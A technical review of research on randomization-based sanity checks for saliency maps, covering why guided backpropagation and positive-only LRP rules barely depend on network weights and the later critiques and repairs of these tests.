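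They also examined whether the structure of convolutional networks could produce the edges in the maps, using a tiny network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a uniform region, the same pattern of ReLUs is on around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it.

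A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Let the brightnesses be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, with the row continuing in the same way at both ends. At each position, the filter adds −2 times the left neighbour, 1 times the pixel itself and 0.5 times the right neighbour. In an even stretch this comes to −0.5 times the brightness, so the ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. Only the two positions on either side of the jump give positive values, 1.5 and 5.5. The gradient map of the row is:

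0, 0, −2, −1, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0

The map still picks out the edge even though the weights are arbitrary and the network has learned nothing. Different weights would give different values at the edge, and some filters would miss it because all their ReLUs would be off.

This example uses the gradient map, which passed the tests, so edges in a map do not by themselves show that a method is insensitive to the weights. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen with many stacked layers, but they derived this for only one layer. The edges may also not be a mistake here. Another reviewer pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is basically an edge detector with some pooling, so a correct explanation of it might well show edges.

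The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) takes the comparison further, describing guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as "essentially edge detectors". The erratum gives a reason to be more careful, at least about guided backpropagation. Resetting a network's lower layers changes the guided backpropagation map, but an edge detector's output does not depend on the network.

### How far the verdicts reach

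In the full paper, the gradient map, the simplest method and one of the noisiest, passed, and the only two methods that failed outright both use guided backpropagation. These results don't show that saliency methods in general ignore a network's weights. The workshop version may have encouraged that reading, because there Adebayo and colleagues concluded broadly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Summaries also get the list of failures wrong. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the deconvolutional method, although the 2018 paper discussed that method only through other people's work.

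Adebayo and colleagues described their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". In a later talk, Adebayo said more bluntly that the checks show only whether a method is invariant, not whether it is good. A useless method can easily pass. For example, a program could fill the map with random noise, using the network's weights as the seed for its random numbers. Resetting the weights or training on other labels would change the seed and produce unrelated noise, so the program would pass both tests with a correlation of about zero.

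A map that fails the test because it does not depend on a network's weights can still depend on its architecture. Architecture matters, since convolutional networks with random weights already extract useful features from images. Adebayo and colleagues advised using methods that produce such maps only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which rules out debugging a trained network.

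Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, later treated random weights and wrong labels as faults that could happen by accident, for example through a coding error that resets part of a network. They again found a group of methods that modify the backward pass and do not respond to the higher layers, so these methods are ineffective at detecting such a reset.

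A later test with wrong labels gave less encouraging results than the 2018 one, even for the methods that had passed. Researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs and trained a network on it. For a given training image, they compared the maps from a network that had learned the image with its correct label and from one that had learned it with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including gradient maps. A method that passes the data randomization test, in which all the labels are random, may therefore still not expose an individual mislabelled image.

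In another experiment from the same study, the researchers pasted all the birds onto a sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest, and the network learned to rely on the backgrounds. It could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture. All 15 methods they tested gave weight to the background, including guided backpropagation, which fails the randomization tests. But the comparison that showed the closer match used each method's own map of the background as part of the standard, so a method that traced whatever was in the picture could probably do well on it.

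The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a fictional company that sold animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions, and maps made with gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. They rejected the network trained on mislabelled data, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods in that order, but they overwhelmingly relied on its wrong predictions and not on the maps. The network that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the network anyway.

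## Why some methods barely use the weights

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a one-layer network whose gradient maps show edges even without training, because the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. Those ReLUs have 2⁹ = 512 possible on-off patterns, so the gradient map of an image of any size has at most 512 different values.

This network does not show why guided backpropagation fails the randomization tests while the gradient map passes. Its score is an unweighted sum of ReLU outputs, so the backward signal reaching each ReLU is 1. Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only in blocking negative signals, so here the two methods give the same map. Their maps differ only when a layer above has weights of both signs.

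### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network that has a convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU after each filter, and a fully connected layer that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs. They assumed that every weight in both layers is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, centred on zero.

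Take one patch of the image, meaning the pixels that a filter covers at one position. Let w be a filter and v the weight that connects its ReLU to the class score. The three methods combine the filters differently:

gradient map = sum of v × w over the filters that are on

deconvolutional network = sum of max(v, 0) × w over all filters

guided backpropagation = sum of max(v, 0) × w over the filters that are on

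A filter is on when its weighted sum of the patch is positive, meaning it points within 90 degrees of the patch. If the filters are random, the ones that are on lean away from the patch in every direction, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points in the same direction as the patch.

For example, suppose the patch has two pixels with values (3, 1), and there are eight filters: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and the negatives of these four. The first four are on, and they add up to (3, 1). If one class gives them the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1, the gradient is (1, −3), which is at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only the first and fourth filters and gives (2, −1). A class with the opposite weights has the gradient (−1, 3), and guided backpropagation gives (1, 2).

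Both guided backpropagation results resemble the patch, each with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They still depend on the class because there are so few filters. With hundreds of filters, it matters little which ones have positive weights, and every class gives roughly the patch.

Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation in this random network gives approximately the input image, whatever the class. The gradient map gives noise because the positive and negative values of v cancel, and the deconvolutional network gives noise because the filters that are on cancel with those that are off. Recovering the image therefore requires both the ordinary ReLU and the extra one on the backward sweep. The proof assumes that all patches have the same overall brightness, because each patch contributes its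 direction but not its size.

The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the patch. For 3-by-3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimated that at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit covers the whole image, which is more than 150,000 numbers for a typical photograph. Local connections are therefore the other main reason the maps look so clear.

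Their experiments with a photograph of a tabby cat fit this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation showed the cat. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise. Even after the researchers shrank the photograph and used 70,000 hidden units, the result was worse than with a convolutional network that had 64 filters.

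Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. On the backward sweep, the signal returns only to the unit that had that value, which is usually on. Max-pooling therefore helps select active filters, which the deconvolutional network doesn't otherwise do. When the researchers added max-pooling to the random network, the deconvolutional map changed from noise to a recognizable cat.

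The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are not random. Nie and colleagues argued that trained filters respond to specific patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out and the map becomes a partial copy of the image. They also argued that the class hardly matters, because tracing back from any two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 gives nearly the same map. VGG-16 is an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Their evidence that the maps would be so similar was that two randomly chosen units had weights with similar histograms. This evidence is weak, because two units can have the same spread of weights attached to different inputs.

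The experiments on trained networks support the conclusion better. For 10,000 ImageNet images, the researchers compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the two classes' maps differed much more for the gradient than for the other two methods. The researchers also loaded trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background as they loaded more of the convolutional layers, but loading the fully connected layers made almost no difference. This agrees with the erratum to the randomization tests, which traced changes in the map to the lower layers. Removing the background also distinguishes guided backpropagation from a simple edge detector, which keeps background edges.

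*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) accepted that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image and proposed a remedy called RectGrad. At each layer, RectGrad passes back a signal only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative values removed at the end. A higher threshold was meant to keep the sharp pictures and remove what was irrelevant to the decision. A year later, RectGrad also failed the parameter randomization test.

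### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Nie and colleagues thanked Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof of their first theorem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf then studied a wider set of methods that alter the backward pass, including several versions of LRP, in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). LRP's basic rule passes back both positive and negative contributions, while a popular variant, the z⁺-rule, passes back only the positive ones. Deep Taylor decomposition uses this rule for layers that follow a ReLU, and so does excitation backpropagation.

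The z⁺-rule amounts to multiplying by one matrix per layer. If v is a list that marks the chosen class, then:

map = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × v

Every entry in every Z is zero or positive. Each column of the product is the map that one unit at the top would give. Multiplying by another such matrix replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones. Because these mixtures contain no negative amounts, each new column lies between the old ones, so the columns get closer together with each layer.

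Suppose every layer has the matrix:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 1]]

The columns of A are (1, 3) and (2, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. Multiplying A by itself gives [[7, 4], [6, 7]], whose columns have a cosine of about 0.94. A third layer gives [[19, 18], [27, 19]], with a cosine of about 0.99. After one layer, the second pixel gets more credit for the first class, and the first pixel gets more for the second class. After three layers, the second pixel gets more credit for both classes. If the 2 in A were −2, the cosines would be about 0.14, −0.20 and 0.15, so the columns would not become nearly parallel.

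In the limit, all the columns are multiples of a single list c, so the product has rank one. Whatever v is, the map is c times some number. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so the class can change at most the sign. Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices themselves converge to a matrix with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

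Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. The researchers simulated chains of random matrices with sizes based on VGG-16. When half the entries were zero and the rest positive, the columns became identical, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

Convolutions slow this convergence because filters at distant positions share no pixels, so their columns are at right angles. Convergence then happens separately at each position. The upper layers can still make one region of the map brighter than another, but cannot change the details inside it.

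### Which methods converge

To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at a chosen layer with a random list of numbers and passed it back as usual. They repeated this with a second random list and computed the cosine between the two results at each lower layer. A cosine near 1 means the starting signal no longer affects the direction of the result. They used five random lists for each of 200 images on three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a small six-layer network.

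| Method | Convergence |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule (same as gradient × input in these networks) | no |
| DeepLIFT | no |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative scores kept apart | yes, among the fastest |
| LRP, positive contributions only | yes, among the fastest |
| LRP, positive weighted 2 and negative 1 | yes |
| LRP, positive weighted 5 and negative 4 | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
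| PatternNet | yes, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | yes, but more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolutional network, RectGrad | yes |

The methods that fully converged reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The positive-only rule had a median above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. Gradient maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM do not have this problem because they use the true gradient.

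The two versions of DeepLIFT are the best evidence for the mechanism. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative scores separately but lets each affect the other as they pass through a layer. When the researchers removed this interaction and changed nothing else, the method converged, as the theory predicts.

The theory does not cover every method in the table. Guided backpropagation and its relatives apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues relied on the image-recovery result to explain these methods. They could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, and their evidence came from one set of patterns. PatternAttribution passed every version of the constant-shift test in 2017 but failed when Sixt and colleagues reset the weights.

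The convergence shows up in the maps. Sixt and colleagues used the positive-only rule to explain both the "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores for one photograph, and the two maps were almost identical. Across the 200 images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They suggested that researchers had missed this partly because most ImageNet photographs show only one kind of object, so nobody needed maps that differed between classes.

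Several groups had noticed the weak dependence on the class and tried to fix it. One fix subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Another uses LRP's basic rule in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. With the second fix, VGG-16 maps changed when Sixt and colleagues reset the weights, but mostly by becoming brighter or darker in places. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converged.

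Recent papers report similar behaviour. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared maps for VGG-16's top two predicted classes on 50 photographs. Every relevance rule except LRP's basic rule ranked the pixels almost the same way for both classes. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that one of its own relevance methods was insensitive to resetting VGG-16's last three layers. It also attributed this to non-negative weight matrices, but through a different mechanism, in which the signal grows so large that the last layers have little effect.

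A method that does not converge can still give maps that partly resemble the originals after the weights are randomized. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between the maps that a close variant of LRP's basic rule gave before and after a full reset of VGG-16. This is probably because the rule multiplies by the input, which also keeps the outline of the bird visible in gradient × input maps.

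### The alignment account

The image-recovery theory explains guided backpropagation and the rank-one theory explains the positive-only version of LRP (the z⁺-rule), but neither explains both. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proposed a single explanation. In the backward pass, guided backpropagation drops negative signals, the z⁺-rule drops negative weights, and RectGrad drops small contributions. They showed that in each case the remaining signal matches the layer's activations better than the full gradient would.

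They then proved two results for a network with one hidden layer. The first extends the image-recovery theorem to all of these methods, and to any random weights whose distribution is the same in every direction. The second shows that the closer the signal is to the hidden layer's activations, the closer the map is to the input. The eight filters from earlier show this effect, although they do not meet the theorem's condition that the weights be at right angles and equally long. The four active filters have activations of 3, 1, 4 and 2. If the signals reaching them are in the same proportions, the result is (9, 3), which points in exactly the same direction as the patch.

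In a deep network, this effect builds up because each layer passes down a signal that resembles the activations below it, which helps the next layer do the same. Random weights in the upper layers do not interrupt the process, so resetting them barely changes the map.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues started with the ordinary gradient in VGG-16 and replaced it with one of the altered rules, one layer at a time from the top. The maps became more similar to the input image with each replacement. The similarity was higher in a network with random weights than in a trained one, whose weights are further from meeting the theorem's conditions.

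Zheng and colleagues also tested the earlier theories experimentally. In 2018, Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights. Zheng and colleagues found that weights from another distribution that favours no direction worked about as well, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse. They presented this as a failed prediction of the 2018 theory, but that theory didn't cover other distributions. The result shows that the 2018 assumption was stricter than necessary.

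Zheng and colleagues disagreed more sharply with Sixt and colleagues, arguing that if the map always converges to one direction, no change to the top layers should affect it. They set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the input connections in a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, so they are sensitive to some changes in the upper layers. But the rank-one theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights tends to produce both. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the theorem explains what happens after a random reset.

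Binder and colleagues offered a third explanation in 2023, that a few large activations dominate the decision and persist after the weights are reset. Zheng and colleagues made one set of maps using only the largest 10% of a layer's activations and another using only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two sets matched in the higher layers, which is evidence against Binder's explanation.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that these maps do not score pixels, but instead show the input information that the network uses in its decision. The first claim follows from their theorems. The second is harder to accept, because a network with random weights has learned nothing to base a decision on, yet its map is close to the whole image. The map seems to show what gets through the network's filters, whether or not the decision depends on it.

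Their main evidence for the second half came from feeding maps back into a network as if they were images. They used guided backpropagation maps from a network that classified small photographs with 92.47% accuracy, and measured how much the evidence for the predicted class changed in the last layer. The network's original predictions were more often correct for images where this evidence stayed nearly the same than for images where it changed a lot. This could make the maps useful for spotting doubtful predictions. But a guided backpropagation map looks like a drawing of the object, and a network may recognize a drawing whether or not it shows what the network relied on in the photograph. Feeding in the output of an edge detector would have helped to test whether the network was just recognizing a drawing, but Zheng and colleagues compared their measure only with ones that insert or remove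 pixels.

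## Objections to the randomization tests, from 2018 on

The theories above explain why some methods fail the randomization tests, but they do not show that the tests are good. Researchers have questioned the tests since 2018, and several critics had invented methods that did badly on them.

### Signs and black pixels

In a 2018 workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that trained and random networks gave similar maps, both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in June. They attributed the similarity to the analysis, which had discarded the signs of the scores and included pixels that integrated gradients always scores as zero.

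Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. When two maps are compared by absolute value, these pixels tie for last place in both, below every pixel of the pen stroke. The rank correlation between the maps is therefore high even if the two networks are unrelated.

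The size of the effect follows from the definition of rank correlation. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining pixels have unrelated positive scores. If tied pixels share the average of their places, then for a large image:

rank correlation ≈ 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

If two saliency maps are zero at the same pixels and the absolute values of the remaining pixels are ranked independently at random, the expected Spearman rank correlation between the maps is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation.

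Sundararajan and Taly then reran the cascade of resets on 50 MNIST images, counting only the pixels of the pen stroke. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, but levelled off at around 0.4. Integrated gradients multiplies by the image, so maps from two unrelated networks still share the brightness of the digit. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by two different sets of random numbers, the results had an average correlation of 0.424 over the same pixels, so 0.4 was about as low as the correlation could go.

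Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to 0.0, even with the black pixels included. With signs, the zeros rank between the negative and positive scores, where they no longer raise the correlation.

These numbers contradict the claim that integrated gradients ignores the weights. But the floor of 0.42 supports part of the original complaint, because the remaining similarity comes entirely from the digit, not the network. Sundararajan and Taly said they had not shown that the methods were trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown they were untrustworthy. They examined one method on one dataset.

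In the October paper, "Sanity checks for saliency maps", Adebayo and colleagues responded to the objection by reporting the rank correlation both with and without signs and dropping the claim that explanations in general looked the same for random and trained networks. The abstract of the workshop paper now has a note saying that the longer paper replaces it and addresses the June objections.

The two groups still disagreed about how to display the maps. Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately, and parts of an "8" changed sign as the weights were reset. They also pointed out that rescaling each map to a fixed range hides the sum of the scores, which approached zero as the network lost its evidence for the original label. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps anyway, arguing that this would not affect how people perceive them, but neither group tested its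 view on people.

### Images and text

If integrated gradients maps change little when the model's weights are reset because of the input image, the effect should be weaker for inputs without visual structure, such as text. Researchers at Facebook AI tested this in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They computed integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − x′), the difference between the input and the reference.

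On Inception, maps without this factor looked random from the third stage of the cascade on, while maps with it still showed the object. Removing the factor roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after a reset.

For text, the researchers used BERT, a language model they had trained further to tell positive from negative film reviews. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients scores each number, and the researchers added up the scores to get one per word. After a reset, the maps' median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero, with or without the factor. The lists have no outline that the factor could carry into the map, and the positive and negative scores probably cancel in the sum.

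The contrast between images and text is less clear than it looks, because the researchers used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also computed rank correlations, which had medians near zero for both. The difference is mainly in what a person sees, since a scrambled map of a bird still looks like a bird, while scrambled scores on a sentence don't look like anything in particular. The researchers advised users to compute their maps both ways and compare them.

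### The task as a confounder

The 2018 tests used photographs and digits in which one object fills the picture. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that this choice alone could make a method fail. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network that passes on the contents of the image could reasonably give the same map. The two maps would then match, and the method would fail the test, even if it were accurate for both networks.

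They put the argument in terms of causes. The map depends on the image and on the network. The task affects both, because it determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher tests it on. A common cause of this kind is called a confounder. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy was to compare the maps on every task that the image could have come from, and to average the differences:

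effect for image x = sum over tasks t of P(t given x) × [map from the network trained on t − map from the random network]

The formal argument has a weak point, because the 2018 test compares two networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed already prevents the task from confounding the comparison. The formula instead captures how the effect of training on the map differs from task to task. That difference matters just as much for the verdicts, and Yona and Greenfeld's experiments support it.

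In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to detect whether the digit was complete. An intact digit could appear in either this task or ordinary digit recognition. For such a digit, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a random network and a network trained to recognize digits, but a clearly different map for the network trained to detect missing halves.

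In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape, if any, and a second learned to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The gradient map and guided backpropagation both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The version with photographs paired a small ImageNet picture from one group of classes, such as espresso or banana, with one from a second group, such as baboon or payphone. The label was always the class from the first group, and the pictures' positions were random. A ResNet-18 classifier reached about 77% test accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, and for the same classifier before it had trained on the pairs, they highlighted both pictures.

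So guided backpropagation passes a randomization test when the image contains something the network has learned to ignore. This is consistent with the theory in the previous section, because a network that never has to compute a score for baboons may learn to discard information about them well below its top layers. Sixt and colleagues found that the positive-only rule gave nearly the same map for a cat and a spaniel, but their network had to recognize both.

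Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is limited because they judged example maps by eye, the practice that the 2018 tests were meant to replace. Their corrected test also averages over tasks, so a method that responds on one artificial task will usually pass. They recognized this and concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since the gradient map and guided backpropagation both pass it. They still agreed that nobody should debug a network with a method that does not depend on that network.

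### Why noise scores well

Binder, Weber and colleagues, a group mostly based in Berlin, criticized the test on two other grounds in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They started from a conflict between two kinds of evaluation. Guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly in tests that randomize the network, but they did much better than the gradient map, gradient × input and integrated gradients in tests that alter the image. All six researchers except Weber were among the inventors of LRP, so they had a stake in the result, as Sundararajan and Taly had in theirs.

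Their first argument is about SSIM, whose score for each window is:

SSIM = [(2·μA·μB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1)] × [(2·σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)]

Here μA and μB are the averages of maps A and B in the window, σA² and σB² are their variances, and σAB is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. C1 and C2 are small constants. The first factor is at most 1. If the maps are unrelated noise, σAB is zero, so the score is at most:

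C2 / (σA² + σB² + C2)

For maps on a scale from 0 to 1, a common choice is C2 = 0.0009. If both variances are 0.05, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.009. Pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect result, because a low score counts as sensitivity to the weights.

Adebayo had already acknowledged that a useless method could pass. Under the SSIM formula, noise also improves the score of any method, including one that ignores the network, because a lower SSIM counts as better in this test. Suppose a method always draws the same outline, with a variance of 0.01, and adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.04. The maps from before and after randomization then each have a variance of 0.05, their covariance is 0.01, and their averages are equal. The SSIM is 0.0209 / 0.1009, or about 0.21. Without the noise, the same method would score 1.

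Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test cannot show whether a low score for a gradient map comes from the reset, from this noise or from both. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between maps, so changing the measure does not solve the problem.

### What a reset leaves in place

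The other argument is about the network, whose lower layers still work as before when a researcher resets only the upper ones. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of still water, nothing above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the water blank before and after the reset. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomized the rest five times and made LRP maps of three photographs. The water, grass and skin stayed unimportant in the maps throughout, while the outline of a fish and the contours of the fingers holding it continued to stand out.

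Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset a single layer in ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after the reset were strongly correlated. A faithful map should not change much if the network's output hardly changes.

For ReLU networks without skip connections, they argued that strong activations tend to stay influential after a reset. Suppose the activations in one group are at least K times as large as those in another, and a unit above has random weights centred on zero. If the strong group contributes positively, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no greater than:

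½ − (1/π) × arctan(K / √(number of weak ÷ number of strong))

With groups of equal size and K = 10, that is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the weak activations are a hundred times as numerous. The theorem covers a single unit. Zheng and colleagues later found that the weakest activations gave the same maps as the strongest, which is evidence against extending the theorem to a whole network.

This argument holds for partial resets. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation still roughly reproduces the image at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer remains. It also doesn't explain the near-identical maps for two different classes, because that comparison involves no reset.

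Binder and colleagues also asked how the test is useful in practice, since nobody deploys a network with random upper layers. The 2020 debugging study had already described one relevant case, in which a coding error can accidentally reset part of a network.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

The experiment that altered the images used three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map, the researchers took the 30 highest-scoring patches of the photograph, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, replaced them one at a time with the same patches from a blurred copy, and tracked how far the classifier's confidence fell. The better a map identifies the patches that matter, the faster the confidence should fall. It fell substantially faster with guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the three gradient-based methods.

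This result is hard to interpret because blurring changes a patch full of edges much more than a patch of clear sky. A map that traces the edges in a photograph will therefore pick the patches where blurring has the largest effect, whether or not the map depends on the network. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from tracing edges. The advantage could also arise because gradient maps are too noisy to rank patches well.

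Binder and colleagues acknowledged that blurred patches make an image partly implausible and that altering it in other ways would give other results. They still saw an advantage in altering the image, because the test then examines the trained network that people use. ROAR, the subject of the next section, was an attempt to deal with the problem of implausible images.

They also misdescribed the 2018 work, writing that Adebayo and colleagues had tested unsigned maps and that integrated gradients "suddenly passes" with signs. That was true of the workshop paper, but they cited the later paper, which had reported results both with and without signs.

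In their preprint, Binder, Weber and colleagues argued against using top-down resets to rank methods. In the published version (2023), they cautioned more generally against relying on any single criterion. In both versions, they accepted that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour changes, and they recommended using the similarity score only to decide whether a reset has any effect on the map.

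### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggested leaving out the pixels that the lower layers ignore, or the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They admitted that these fixes would have to be tailored to each type of network, but much of the original test's appeal is that it works on any type.

Two of their co-authors, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, then worked on more general fixes. Hedström, Weber and colleagues presented two of these in *Sanity Checks Revisited* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. A longer paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, followed in 2024.

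The smooth version of the test tries to remove noise from the maps before comparing them. It makes 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, averages their maps for the trained network and for the reset one, and compares the two averages. It also resets the layers from the bottom up, so that the lower layers don't keep what they learned.

As expected, the gradient-based methods looked less sensitive under this version, while guided backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP barely changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so around nine-tenths of the gap remained. Either noise was not the main reason the methods differed, or averaging 50 copies leaves most of it in. Hedström and colleagues also noted that noise is arguably a property of a method, so removing it before the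 test may make methods look better or worse than they would in real use.

The efficient version does not compare maps at all. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread out:

entropy = −(sum over bins of p × log p), where p is the share of pixels in the bin

test score = (entropy after a full reset − entropy before) / entropy before

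Suppose six pixels of an eight-pixel map fall into one bin and two into another, which gives an entropy of 0.56. If the reset spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the test score is about 1.5. A map of random numbers is as disordered before the reset as after it, so it should score about zero.

This deals with noise, but the entropy depends only on which scores occur, not on where they are. If a reset moved all the importance from the bird to the branch, and the two were the same size, the test score would be zero.

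Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. The image-recovery theory suggests that it may rank higher because its maps copy nearly the whole image when the network is random. The maps leave much of the background blank when the network is trained, so this change would spread the scores over more bins.

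The researchers compared versions of the test by applying small changes to the images or weights, which should not affect a test's results, and large changes, which should. They combined the outcomes into a reliability score between 0 and 1. The original test did not score highest in any of the 16 comparisons. Its scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, while those of the repaired versions ranged from 0.53 to 0.74. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.651 against 0.650 on VGG-16, so the repairs improve the test but do not fully fix it.

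### How the similarity measure decides the verdict

Researchers still run the test, and their results often depend on how they run it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduced a method for explaining why a network treats two inputs as similar, and tested it on pictures of a bee and a fly. Resetting layers cumulatively, from the top or from the bottom, gave no correlation with the original map above 0.30. Resetting one layer at a time gave a correlation of 0.92 for one of the four layers, so the map hardly depended on that layer by itself.

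The result of a randomization test also depends on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, after the last three layers of VGG-16 were reset, one relevance method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG correlation of about 0.99 with the original maps, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Someone who looked only at SSIM could conclude that the method had responded to the reset.

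Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. After a full reset, these maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches before and after was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Two smooth maps with only positive scores point in roughly the same direction. For example, (5, 5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they disagree about which pixel matters most.

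*Playing the network backward* cites Binder and colleagues and leaves out SSIM on the grounds that structure from the input and strong activations can survive a top-down reset. It keeps HOGs and unsigned rank correlation, but the surviving structure would affect any measure of similarity, and Binder and colleagues had shown that noise distorts rank correlation too.

### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

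*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Despite their objections, Binder and colleagues and Yona and Greenfeld all accept the principle that an explanation must depend on the model. But a faithful map may still fail a particular test. It may barely change after randomization if a skip connection preserves the network's output, or it may highlight the only object in a picture even when the network is random.

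The guided backpropagation result withstands these objections best. Discarded signs and tied black pixels cannot explain it, because the method uses no reference image and its maps also survived randomization on ImageNet photographs. Trained lower layers cannot explain it either, because it persists after a full reset. The paired photographs narrow the result, since guided backpropagation can show, at least in that experiment, which of two objects a network has learned to ignore. On an ordinary photograph of a single bird, though, it cannot show whether the network has learned anything.

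The failure of integrated gradients on the randomization tests is now mostly limited to unsigned heatmaps of images. Its signed scores, and its scores for words in a sentence, do change when the model's weights are randomized.

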